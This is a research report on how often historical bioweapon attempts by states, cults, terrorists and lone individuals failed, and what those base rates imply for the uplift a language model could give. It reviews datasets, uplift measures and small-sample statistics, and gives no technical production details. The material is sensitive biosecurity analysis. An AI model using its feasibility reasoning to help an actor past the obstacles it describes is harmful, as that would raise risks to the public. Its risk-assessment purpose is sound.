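# How often bioweapon development fails, and what that implies about the help a language model could add

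## What is being estimated, and the terms it needs

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms or toxins used deliberately to harm people. States, organised groups and individuals have tried to develop them, and most of the known attempts failed or fell far short of their aims. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain a scientific paper, draft a plan or suggest why an experiment went wrong. Developers and governments want to know whether such help would let people succeed who would otherwise have failed, and this report uses the record of past attempts to estimate how much difference it could make.

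How much a language model could help someone develop a bioweapon depends on how much of the failure has causes that information can remove. Someone who failed for lack of knowledge might have succeeded with a model, but someone stopped by the police would still have failed. A high failure rate alone therefore does not show that a little more information would rarely change the outcome, or that there is a lot of room for a model to improve the odds. Estimating how much of the failure information could prevent requires a few terms, several of which people in the field use loosely.

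### Base rates and uplift

A base rate is the share of past comparable attempts that had a given outcome, which an analyst takes as a starting estimate for new ones. (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the term a little more broadly, for the historic frequency of any event.) The reference class is the set of cases the analyst treats as comparable. Choosing it can change the estimate more than any later calculation, because state programmes with their own laboratories will yield a very different rate from individuals working alone.

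An attempt is a documented effort to acquire, produce or use a biological agent to cause harm; talk and hoaxes do not count. The restriction matters because attacks can be rare either because few people try or because many try and fail. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research association concerned with long-term risks, stresses the shortage of people who try. Most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and those who do seldom have deep biological expertise. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times remains the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. These facts bear on how many people try but don't show how often they succeed, and a language model could change either number.

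Uplift is the change in success rate that a model causes. Relative uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. Absolute uplift is the rate with the model minus the rate without it, in percentage points. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate and adds one percentage point. A reader told only that the rate doubled wouldn't know that 98 of every 100 attempts still fail, and a reader told only that it rose by one point wouldn't know that the same number of attempts now produces twice as many successes. A rise from 50% to 51% is also one point, but hardly anyone would find it as alarming.

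*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favors absolute figures for deciding how much added risk to accept, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. That seems right for the final decision, but relative uplift is useful earlier, when experimental results are used to estimate that risk. Experimenters measure a model's effect on harmless tasks, where success is often much more common than in real attempts. An absolute gain of ten percentage points on such a task cannot simply be applied to an activity that succeeds one time in a hundred. A ratio carries over better, although it may not stay the same.

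The two measures can rank the same people in opposite orders. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) assumes success rates for three types of person in a hypothetical future where AI systems coach people through laboratory work. The first four columns below are his assumptions, and the remaining columns are calculated from them.

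| Type of person | Number of people | Could make a virus in a laboratory today | Could do so with AI coaching | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift | Additional people able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 30,000 |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 points | 2 million |
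| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 points | 1.8 million |

Trained biologists gain the most in percentage points but the least in relative terms. Untrained people gain less than one point, but they are so numerous that this adds far more capable people than the biologists' larger gain. Righetti assumed the ten-point rise for science graduates to explore its consequences; nobody had measured it. The percentages also measure only ability, and very few able people would ever try.

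Published trials often report an odds ratio instead of either measure, where odds are the number of successes for each failure. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington research institute, cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 1% of the internet group had succeeded, about 4.5% of the model group would have, which is nearly the same multiple. But with a success rate of 50% in the internet group, the model group's rate would be about 82%, a relative uplift of only 1.6. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for relative uplift will therefore overstate the effect by a wide margin when success is common.

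*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents contradictory uses of the word "uplift" among leading organisations. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, the British government's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. The word also implies improvement, but a trial may find no effect or a drop in performance, in which case absolute uplift is zero or negative and relative uplift is one or less.

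### Four kinds of actor

No single success rate describes everyone who might try. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, separates states from non-state actors and sketches three profiles of the latter. Together they give four types: the lone novice, the lone expert, the organised group and the state programme. ("Lone" is slightly elastic. Righetti extends it to as many as five people, provided that no state or terrorist organisation directs them.)

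The lone novice has the lowest starting rate because he has little expertise and few resources. Part of the knowledge he lacks is written down, and part is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into writing and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes tacit knowledge as typically the product of years of work. Righetti chose to study lone actors partly because they are among the least able today, which leaves the most room for a model to make a difference. But the novice also tends to lack money, premises and materials, and he would still lack them even if a model gave him all the knowledge he needed.

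A lone expert, with a doctorate or equivalent experience, already knows much of what a model could explain and has practical skills that a model may be unable to teach. His success rate without a model is therefore higher, and the possible relative gain from using one is smaller. A model might still help him outside his specialty, since few biologists are expert in every discipline a weapon would require.

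An organised group has several members, some funding and perhaps a usable facility. It can recruit a specialist where a lone actor would have to ask a language model, so the model's help must be compared with the specialist's. A group's resources do not guarantee success, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was wealthy but failed to build a working biological weapon. They also do not show whether better information would have helped.

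State programmes can draw on teams of scientists, specialised facilities and long periods of time. They have the best chance of producing an agent, so they have the least room for relative uplift. An actor who succeeds half the time can at most double his success rate. Still, a modest gain for a capable state could matter more than a large one for novices, because the state could do more with it. State programmes also vary widely. Righetti cites cost estimates of about $30 million for South Africa's and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's.

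CSIS pictures these differences as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Each actor's expertise, money, equipment and people already provide some of the rungs, and a model adds others. The same help from a model may duplicate what a state already has, supply everything a well-equipped laboratory still lacks, and leave a novice far from being able to cause the harm.

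AI developers often describe the threat actor vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that those of Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no particular actor when they discuss chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Other policies describe different actors. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while the policy of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to an individual with only introductory biology experience. For judging laboratory work, it is more useful to define a novice more strictly, as a person with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. A chemistry graduate with three years of laboratory work might count as a novice under OpenAI's wording, and a trial that recruited such people would not measure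 the help a true beginner receives.

### Three meanings of success

A claim that an attempt "succeeded" can mean that the actor produced an agent, harmed at least one person, or caused mass casualties. Each outcome has its own base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 attempts produced an agent, five hurt someone and none caused mass casualties. The failure rate is then 80%, 95% or 100%, so readers learn very little from a failure rate unless the author names the outcome.

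The anthrax letters of 2001 count as a success in two of the three senses, because whoever sent them had a working agent and killed five people. Five deaths is far below any usual standard of mass casualties. The attack also falls outside what Righetti set out to estimate, which is epidemics, defined as outbreaks of a transmissible disease that cause more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. His threshold is one of many possible ones. An attack with a non-transmissible agent that killed several hundred people would ordinarily be called a mass-casualty event, but his estimate would exclude it, so the phrase "mass casualties" should come with a number.

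The distinction affects uplift as well as the base rate. Righetti assumes that only about one in five attacks with an engineered virus would grow into an epidemic. Doubling the number of people who could produce an agent would double the expected number of epidemics if the newcomers were as capable at every later step as the people who could manage without a model, which is doubtful. People who need a model's help to do the laboratory work may need just as much help with the later steps, in which case the relative uplift in producing an agent overstates the relative uplift in causing harm. The same caution applies to the step before production. CSIS points out that the study with the 4.7-fold odds was evidence about writing a protocol, not about producing an agent.

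### Compared with what?

Uplift compares what a person achieves with the model to a counterfactual, which is what the same person would have achieved without it, using the internet, books and other people. Suppose a person would succeed 0.1% of the time with no source of information, 1% with the internet, and 1.2% with the internet and a model. The model then raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.2. It is easy to compare with the 0.1% by mistake, which gives a factor of twelve and attributes to the model what the internet had already supplied.

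According to Transformer, early sceptics held that a language model could give a malicious person nothing that a search engine did not already offer. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, replies that typing a question and receiving a synthesised answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing to find them. Both sides are partly right. A search engine is the right baseline, but the counterfactual is what a given person would have found and understood without the model. Only a comparison of people with and without a model can settle that, because a document can be online without a given person finding or understanding it.

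The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the same standard in its guidance and calls it marginal risk, defined as the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. It advises developers to measure this risk against the tools that threat actors already have. It adds that a model's effect varies between actors, since some already have a high chance of success by other means. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call the focus on marginal risk generally sensible.

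The baseline is ambiguous because the tools that people "already have" now include other language models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as 2023 technology, with one that includes the most risk-enabling models now available, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by 10% over its predecessor, every release looks minor, but together they raise the rate by about 61%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this danger to that of a frog in slowly heating water, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns against using other models as the only point of comparison.

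The natural baseline for an estimate that starts from history is one without AI. Nearly all the recorded attempts took place before capable language models existed, so their success rate reflects what people managed with books, human help and, in the later cases, the internet. A developer deciding whether to release another model may also reasonably ask how much it adds beyond rival models, but that is a separate question.

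Experiments only approximate this counterfactual. The usual control group has internet access but no AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that control participants may consult a chatbot after hours. Either would shrink the measured difference between the groups. Barring participants from seeking human help increases the difference, because people who can't ask a knowledgeable friend will rely more on the model. This effect is probably minor for a lone novice, but it could account for much of the apparent uplift for an organised group.

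### The order of the estimate

Once the actor, the outcome and the counterfactual are fixed, the analyst counts the documented attempts and estimates a success rate from them. The margins are wide because historical data is scarce, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists among the obstacles to estimating baseline risk. The analyst then sorts the causes of failure into those that information could relieve and those that it could not. This gives the ceiling on uplift, the largest relative uplift possible if information were perfect and every other obstacle stayed as it is. Trials with real people then measure how much uplift existing models deliver, and the analyst converts the result into a yearly risk using how many people try and how much harm a success would do.

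This report covers the ceiling before the trials because the relative uplift measured in a trial can exceed it. Experimenters usually give participants the materials, workspace and permission that a real attempt would lack. An analyst who has already worked out the ceiling will know to ask which obstacles the experiment removed before applying its result to real attempts.

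## What states, groups and individuals attempted, and what came of it

Past efforts to develop biological weapons range from a Soviet programme that lasted about sixty years to attempts by lone criminals to poison one person. Few of these efforts killed anyone, but they progressed to very different stages. Several states built weapons they never used in war. A religious commune in Oregon made hundreds of people ill, while a much richer Japanese cult apparently harmed nobody with a biological agent. Estimating a base rate requires deciding which of these efforts were failures, and researchers who compile lists of incidents have already made part of that decision by choosing what to include.

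### State programmes

Over the past century, twenty-three states had, probably had or possibly had a biological weapons programme, and most of these programmes were small and unsophisticated. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the two largest and most advanced (Carus 2017, *A Short History of Biological Warfare*). Most of the others had only crude means of using what they produced. The usual cost estimates, including those Righetti relies on, come from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation who interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for a 2014 book.

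On those figures, the American programme cost about $700 million over 27 years and yielded a small arsenal with about half a dozen agents. In 1969 the government chose to dismantle it. The Soviet programme cost an estimated $35 billion and employed thousands of people at hundreds of facilities. Soviet scientists turned several long-known agents into weapons. In the programme's last two decades they worked mainly on engineered organisms, and the evidence in Ouagrham-Gormley's book suggests that this work never went beyond the exploratory stage.

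Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that no past programme was completely successful. She measures results against the money and time spent, and by that standard even the superpowers did poorly. Estimating risk requires a different standard, because a government with several working weapons has already done most of what a terrorist group would find difficult. If an analyst counts the American and Soviet programmes as failures, the resulting base rate will reflect value for money and be a poor guide to whether a programme could have killed people.

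Iraq's programme employed about a hundred people, lasted twenty years and spent more than $80 million in its last five years. (Righetti gives $80 million as the cost of the whole programme, which is too low.) Iraq filled bombs with biological agents, but the bombs would have been largely ineffective. South Africa spent more than $30 million over twelve years and obtained only poisonous substances for assassinations. That was a poor result if the government wanted a weapon of war, but a better one if it mainly wanted to kill particular opponents.

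On average, the Soviet Union spent about $580 million a year, the United States $26 million, Iraq at least $16 million during its programme's final five years, and South Africa $2.5 million. These comparisons are rough because the prices come from different decades and economies. The two biggest spenders still got furthest, but the Soviet Union spent fifty times as much as the United States in total and achieved nowhere near fifty times as much. Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) attributes shortfalls of this kind largely to how programmes organised and managed their work.

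None of these four countries carried out a known mass-casualty attack with its biological weapons, though an accidental anthrax leak from the Soviet programme caused harm at Sverdlovsk in 1979. But these programmes were chosen for their size or notoriety, and the selection omits states that did use such weapons. Germany organised a campaign of biological sabotage in the First World War, and Japan attacked China with biological weapons before and during the Second. Almost all the known victims of biological warfare died in those Japanese attacks, and most were Chinese civilians. Righetti reports that Rhodesia killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, but that figure combines deaths from chemical and biological agents.

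These cases are a serious objection to the claim that biological weapons programmes have always failed. They also show that technical sophistication does not reliably predict harm. Carus judges that the known uses since 1945 were essentially no more advanced than German sabotage in the First World War. The superpowers had the best weapons but did not use them, so their casualty figures reflect political decisions as well as technical ability. A base rate for states that counts only deaths would therefore be a poor guide to what a capable state could do if it chose.

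### Organised groups

Aum Shinrikyo is the case that sceptics cite most often, because the cult achieved little despite its large resources. Righetti cites estimates that it was worth between $0.5 billion and $2 billion and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds, adjusted for inflation. Ouagrham-Gormley puts the biological part at about $10 million over six years. That is roughly $1.7 million a year, not far below South Africa's rate of spending. The cult's members included skilled scientists and technicians, some trained in microbiology.

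The Aum cult tried several times to spread biological agents. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998) found no evidence that it had produced any pathogen or toxin. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), at the US National Defense University, likewise lists its efforts as failed attempts to cause mass casualties. The cult did carry out a lethal attack with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, so a general inability to organise one can't explain its biological failure.

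The Rajneeshees, a religious cult with a large commune in rural Oregon, had the more modest aim of taking control of their county. In September 1984 they infected residents of a nearby town to keep people from voting in a local election. An estimated 751 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital, but nobody died. The attack made more people sick than anything Aum did with biological agents, but the cult did not win the election.

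Aum was richer than the Rajneeshees, had trained scientists and wanted to kill on a large scale, but its biological weapons programme harmed no one. The Rajneeshees wanted only to make people temporarily ill, which took much less money and expertise. Counting the two groups together gives a success rate of one in two for harming people, which hides this difference. The Rajneeshee attack caused 751 casualties, but it should get little weight in an estimate of how often attempts at mass killing succeed.

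Al-Qaeda's leaders openly discussed acquiring biological weapons in the late 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States captured documents and found facilities in Afghanistan that showed the beginnings of a programme. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction describes the work as only initial research, undertaken with an interest in causing mass casualties. Righetti cites an estimate that the group had an annual income of about $30 million, adjusted for inflation, so money was probably not the immediate constraint. The war in Afghanistan cut the work short. It is reasonably clear how far al-Qaeda had got by late 2001, but nobody can say whether it would have succeeded with another five or ten years.

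Abandoned projects are similarly hard to interpret. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes the collections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons kept by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves gave up, and in 12 of those cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, planned to use a toxin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. Such plots count as biological or chemical failures, but the plotters may have dropped the unconventional weapon because it was too difficult or simply because something easier would do.

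### Individuals

The 2001 anthrax letters are the deadliest case attributed to an individual working alone with a biological agent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that they infected at least 17 people and killed five. It also cites a 2015 government-commissioned analysis that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters caused any deaths.

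The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He died in 2008, before he could stand trial. If the FBI is right, the letters are almost no evidence of whether a lone novice could succeed. Ivins had worked with anthrax professionally for years, and he had the knowledge, practised skill, material and premises that a novice typically lacks.

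The letters are evidence against some sceptics' claim that a biological attack needs a team. One person was apparently enough, but he already had an expert's training and access to a professional laboratory. The letters therefore belong in the base rate for lone experts, because counting them in a general class of "lone actors" would make novices look more capable than the evidence warrants.

Other individuals who caused harm also had professional access. Carus describes Mitsuru Suzuki, a Japanese physician who allegedly infected colleagues and patients because he resented how he was treated during his medical training. Binder finds that non-state actors very rarely do sophisticated work with biological agents, and that they have done so only in crimes involving insiders. Most people who pursue CBRN weapons outside a state have no significant chemical or biological skills.

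People without insider access have sometimes produced toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms. Righetti mentions a jihadist in Cologne who did so in 2018; German police arrested him before he could use it. He succeeded in producing an agent, but a toxin cannot reproduce or spread from person to person, so the case is weak evidence about anyone's ability to start an epidemic. *Going Viral*, an analysis of bioterrorism after COVID-19 from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, reaches the compatible conclusion that lone actors have been particularly adept at using biological agents, but only at the less sophisticated end of the range.

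Nobody knows how much training most such people had. START has compiled the backgrounds of 541 individuals who used or tried to use CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, of whom 245 pursued a biological agent. It could not establish the education of 393 of the 541. Of the remaining 148, 54 had some postgraduate education. This doesn't show that a third of all such people are experts, because reporters probably mention a doctorate more readily than the lack of one.

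The same collection includes 12 individuals who each killed at least five people, 203 in all. Only one is known to have had an advanced education. This is weak evidence about how much expertise bioweapons require, because most cases in the collection involve chemical weapons, and obtaining a ready-made chemical is a different task from producing a living organism. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, so a list restricted to terrorism would omit them.

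### Eight cases, three failure rates

| Actor | Resources | Years | Agent produced or obtained? | Anyone harmed? | Aim met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $700 million | 27 years, to 1969 | Yes | No known attack | Partly: a small arsenal for the money spent |
| Soviet Union | About $35 billion; thousands of staff | About 60 years | Yes | Yes, by accident in 1979 | Partly: weapons from older agents, none from engineered ones |
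| Iraq | Over $80 million in the last five years; about 100 staff | 20 years | Yes | No known attack | No: largely ineffective weapons |
| South Africa | Over $30 million | 12 years | Yes, but only poisons | Unclear | Partly: suited to assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About $10 million on biological weapons; trained scientists | 6 years, ending in the mid-1990s | No evidence of it | Not with a biological agent | No |
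| Rajneeshees | A large commune | 1984 | Yes | Yes: about 751 ill, no deaths | No: people fell ill, but the cult lost the election |
| Al-Qaeda | Annual income of about $30 million | Late 1990s to 2001 | No evidence of it | No | No |
| Sender of the anthrax letters | One suspected expert with laboratory access | 2001 | Yes | Yes: five deaths | Unknown |

Six of the eight actors produced or obtained an agent, a failure rate of 25%. South Africa's record on harm is unclear. Of the other seven actors, only the Rajneeshees and the sender of the letters deliberately harmed anyone, so 71% failed by that measure. The aim of the letters is also uncertain. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the sender wanted at least in part to spread fear and disrupt society, which the five deaths may well have achieved. The other seven actors had clearer aims, and none fully met them. Their failure rate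 is 100%, or 57% if the three partial results count as successes.

Success also varied widely by type of actor. All four states produced something, compared with one of the three groups. Pooling them gives a 75% success rate at obtaining an agent, which would be too low an estimate for a well-funded government and far too high for a terrorist cell.

The eight famous cases are not a fair sample either. None of them killed 10,000 people, Righetti's threshold for an epidemic, and as far as the record shows, none deliberately killed even a hundred with a biological weapon. Adding Japan's wartime programme would add a case of mass killing and lower the failure rate on that measure from 100% to 89%. Historians remember cases because they were large, lethal or strange, so a serious base rate requires a more systematic list.

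### What the datasets count

Carus's survey is the most detailed list of twentieth-century cases in which someone outside a regular military programme allegedly used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent. Using open sources, he researched 269 allegations and confirmed 180 cases involving terrorists, criminals or people whose motives he could not classify. Another 20 allegations concerned covert action by states, and he found the evidence compelling in 11 of them.

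Of the 180 confirmed cases, 137 were threats or hoaxes. Neither counts as an attempt, so those 137 drop out, and with them three-quarters of the list. In ten of the remaining cases someone showed an interest, in 12 someone acquired an agent, and in 21 someone acquired and used one or tried to. (That last group includes Aum, despite the lack of evidence that it had produced anything.)

Terrorists make up only a small part of the survey, and the Rajneeshees are the only ones confirmed to have made people ill. The share of terrorists who "succeeded" therefore depends almost entirely on how many others an analyst counts as having tried.

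| Terrorist cases counted as attempts | Number | Share that harmed people |
|---|---|---|
| All allegations | 54 | 1.9% |
| Confirmed cases | 27 | 3.7% |
| Confirmed cases without threats and hoaxes | 14 | 7.1% |
| Cases in which the group acquired an agent | 8 | 12.5% |
| Cases in which the group used an agent or tried to | 5 | 20% |

An estimate of uplift should count between eight and 14 attempts. Eight groups or individuals acquired an agent, and some of the six "interest" cases also involved efforts to acquire one, though others may have been mere curiosity. Between 88% and 93% of attempts therefore failed to harm anyone. The survey ends before the anthrax letters. If they are classed as terrorism, including them would raise the success rate among groups and individuals who acquired an agent from one in eight to two in nine.

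The five cases of use differ in their aims and in how well they are documented. The protest group Dark Harvest wanted to draw attention to contaminated land in Scotland and apparently had no wish to hurt anyone. In Kenya, people associated with the Mau Mau independence movement targeted livestock. Polish resistance organisations reportedly used biological agents against German forces in the Second World War, and a Polish official claimed that this killed 200 Germans, but nobody has confirmed it. If Dark Harvest and the Mau Mau are excluded because they did not set out to harm people with the agent, one of the remaining three cases is a confirmed success. Accepting the Polish claim raises the number of successes to two. Published failure rates for bioterrorism can therefore vary widely depending on which cases and claims are counted, even when nobody disputes the historical facts.

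Criminals acquired agents in 23 confirmed cases, compared with eight for terrorists, and used or tried to use them in 16. Many wanted to murder a particular person or extort money, and Carus lists no criminal case in which the aim was mass murder. He warns against generalising too readily from criminals to terrorists, although both face many of the same practical obstacles. The criminal cases are useful for estimating whether a novice can obtain an agent, but much less so for estimating whether he could kill thousands of people.

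START's *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database* records 517 ideologically motivated events from 1990 to 2016, counting plots and "proto-plots" as well as attacks and failed attempts to use an agent. Of these events, 107 involved biological agents and 400 involved chemical ones (NDU Press, 2018). POICN is valuable because it includes efforts that ended before an attack, as most failures do. But a plot may be little more than a conversation, so some entries fall short of an attempt.

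The successor to POICN contains 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which about 132 (22%) involved a biological agent. Of those, 28 reached an attack or attempted attack, so about four in five ended earlier. Just over half of the biological events involved toxins, and every biological attack or attempted attack in the database since 2011 has used one. Toxins can't start an epidemic, so fewer than half of the biological events are relevant to estimating epidemic risk.

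Binder's report also has a "success %" column, which gives the share of events involving any of the four weapon types that became attacks. The figure is 61% for cults, 35% for Islamists and 9% for right-wing extremists. Unsuccessful attacks are counted too, so a plot can be a "success" by this measure without injuring anyone. Using 61% in a risk model as the chance that a cult produces a working weapon would be a serious error.

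Both versions of the database exclude purely criminal events, which matters particularly for lone actors. Individuals were responsible for only 14% of the ideological events, but for 87% of the 71 events so far in a separate database of crimes that START has begun. Those events are mostly from 2014 to 2023. About 29 involved a biological agent, in every case a toxin, and nine became attacks or attempted attacks. An analyst who estimates a base rate for lone individuals from terrorism data alone will miss much of the relevant evidence, because motive has much less to do with whether a person can produce the agent than with whom he wants to hurt.

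Tin and colleagues, in *Bioterrorism* (2022), used a third source, the Global Terrorism Database, which covers attacks but not plots that never reached that stage. They found 33 attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or 0.02% of all terrorist attacks in the database. The attacks caused nine deaths and 806 injuries. The 751 people whom the Rajneeshees made ill would account for 93% of the injuries, so the average of 24 injuries per attack does not describe a typical attack.

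A Combating Terrorism Center article draws on the same database as Tin and colleagues but counts 38 biological attacks over the same fifty years, five more than they do. The treatment of repeated attacks is a bigger problem. Tin and colleagues attribute most of the reported attacks to a single suspected perpetrator in the United States, so one person's campaign appears as many events. Yet they list only one event in Japan, although the Aum cult tried repeatedly to use biological agents. The count therefore gives one expert's success much more weight than the cult's repeated failures. An analyst who wants to know how often people succeed should count people or groups, and treat each campaign as a single attempt.

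### What the lists miss

All of these datasets rely on public information, and its availability varies greatly from country to country. Over a third of the individuals in START's collection operated in the United States. Binder thinks the most likely explanation is that American courts publish more, rather than that the country has more such offenders. The Chinese government reported 22 CBRN events by a single group in 1998 and only two others from 1990 to 2024. These numbers therefore don't measure how many people tried in either country.

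Some successes have probably escaped notice, since a poisoning that doctors mistook for ordinary illness would not be in any of the lists. Carus notes that nearly all bioterrorists wanted to keep their use of an agent secret, and that some would-be murderers hoped their victims would appear to have died naturally. The first official account of the Rajneeshee attack appeared in 1997, thirteen years later.

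Failures are even easier to miss than successes. Someone who tries for a few months at home, gets nowhere and tells nobody leaves no trace. Missing successes make the recorded failure rate too high, while missing failures make it too low, and for small-scale harm it is hard to tell which effect is larger. Thousands of unexplained deaths would attract intense investigation, however, so a successful mass killing is less likely to go unrecorded than a failed attempt. The true failure rate for attempted mass killing is therefore probably at least as high as the recorded one.

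The frequency of attempts has also changed over time. Of Carus's confirmed cases, 40 of the 56 criminal cases and 19 of the 27 terrorist cases took place in the 1990s, and he saw reason to fear deadlier attacks. The anthrax letters followed within a year of his last revision. But in START's data, ideologically motivated CBRN events have declined since about 2000, with surges around particular conflicts, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates about one bioterrorism incident a year from the 2015 data and cites other estimates, for bioterrorism and biological crimes, that range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. Differences in definition alone could explain much of that tenfold range, since some lists include hoaxes.

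None of these counts include plots from 2025 or 2026. START last updated its public database, the *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, on 31 December 2024, so it cannot show whether anyone has since used a chatbot to plan a biological attack. Its entries for 2023 and 2024 are probably incomplete too, because details of a plot often emerge only years later, and START has repeatedly added older cases. Evidence of a chatbot's role would take even longer to appear, since it would usually depend on prosecutors or an AI company releasing the user's conversations.

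## Estimating a failure rate from few cases

If all ten attempts on a list failed, the observed failure rate is 100%, but the eleventh could still succeed. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, all ten would fail about 35% of the time. A failure rate estimated from a few cases therefore needs a range that includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the same record.

### How much a run of failures can establish

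When every observed attempt has failed, an analyst can estimate how high the true success rate could be before such a run became implausible, which by convention means a probability below 5%. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 0.05. The bound is about 26% after ten failures and about 10% after 30. Ten failures out of ten therefore support the claim that at least 74% of such attempts fail, which is much weaker than the claim that they all do.

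Dividing three by the number of failures, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. If the true success rate were high enough to produce three successes on average, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%, so higher rates are implausible. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, but only when there are more than 30 cases. With ten cases, the rule gives 30% instead of the exact 26%.

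*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no cardiac arrests among the first 100. The hospital can conclude that the risk is probably below 3%, but not that it is zero. It can narrow that range by observing another hundred patients, whereas someone who studies bioterrorism might wait decades for that many cases.

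A single success does not make the estimate much more precise. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 0.3% to 45%. At the bottom of that range, ten attempts would produce a success only 2.5% of the time, and at the top they would produce one or none only 2.5% of the time. (The bounds for unbroken failure put the whole 5% at the top, because a success rate can't fall below zero. Splitting it in the same way would raise the bound after ten failures from 26% to 31%.)

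The Rajneeshee attack is the only confirmed success among the terrorist cases in Carus's survey. One success is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, as the ranges below show.

| Terrorist cases counted as attempts | Harmed people | Observed success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed cases, including threats and hoaxes | 1 of 27 | 3.7% | 0.1% to 19% |
| Without threats and hoaxes | 1 of 14 | 7.1% | 0.2% to 34% |
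| Acquired an agent | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 0.3% to 53% |
| Used an agent or tried to | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% to 72% |

All four ranges overlap heavily, so the difference between 7% and 12.5% is too weak to support an argument. The ranges also leave the maximum help a language model could add very uncertain, because a success rate of 34% could at most triple, while one of 0.2% could in principle rise five-hundredfold.

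Even these ranges are too narrow, because they account only for random variation. The formula assumes that every attempt was equally likely to succeed and that no attempt influenced another. Neither assumption is true of a list that includes both a wealthy cult and a handful of protesters.

### Which cases belong together

Adding cases narrows the range of plausible failure rates but often makes the list less relevant. Righetti takes several counts from START's database and Carus's survey. In each count, success means only that the attacker obtained a weapon. The ranges here are calculated from his counts.

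| Cases | Obtained a weapon | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| START: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 263 of 581 | 45% | 41% to 49% |
| START: biological only | 26 of 130 | 20% | 14% to 28% |
| START: biological, individuals only | 10 of 48 | 21% | 10% to 35% |
| Carus: biological, terrorists only | 8 of 14 | 57% | 29% to 82% |

The first row has the narrowest range but is the least useful for this purpose, because most of its cases are chemical. An analyst who applied it to a lone actor seeking a biological agent would be confident in a figure well outside the range for the 48 relevant cases. Carus's higher figure comes from a short list compiled under different rules, and Righetti considers it an overestimate for his purposes.

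Righetti also looks outside unconventional weapons for clues about the practical side of an attack, such as avoiding arrest. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target (6%), while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded (78%). He treats these rates as outer limits. Rates this far apart can support almost any prior opinion, so an analyst's reasons for choosing a reference class matter more than the size of the sample.

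Pooling states with non-state actors causes a similar problem. Six of the eight well-known programmes and attacks described earlier obtained an agent, which gives a range of 35% to 97% for the success rate. The four states all succeeded, which gives 40% to 100%, while one of the three organised groups did, which gives 1% to 91%. The pooled range is narrower than the range for groups mostly because it includes government programmes, so the groups' range is the appropriate one for a terrorist cell.

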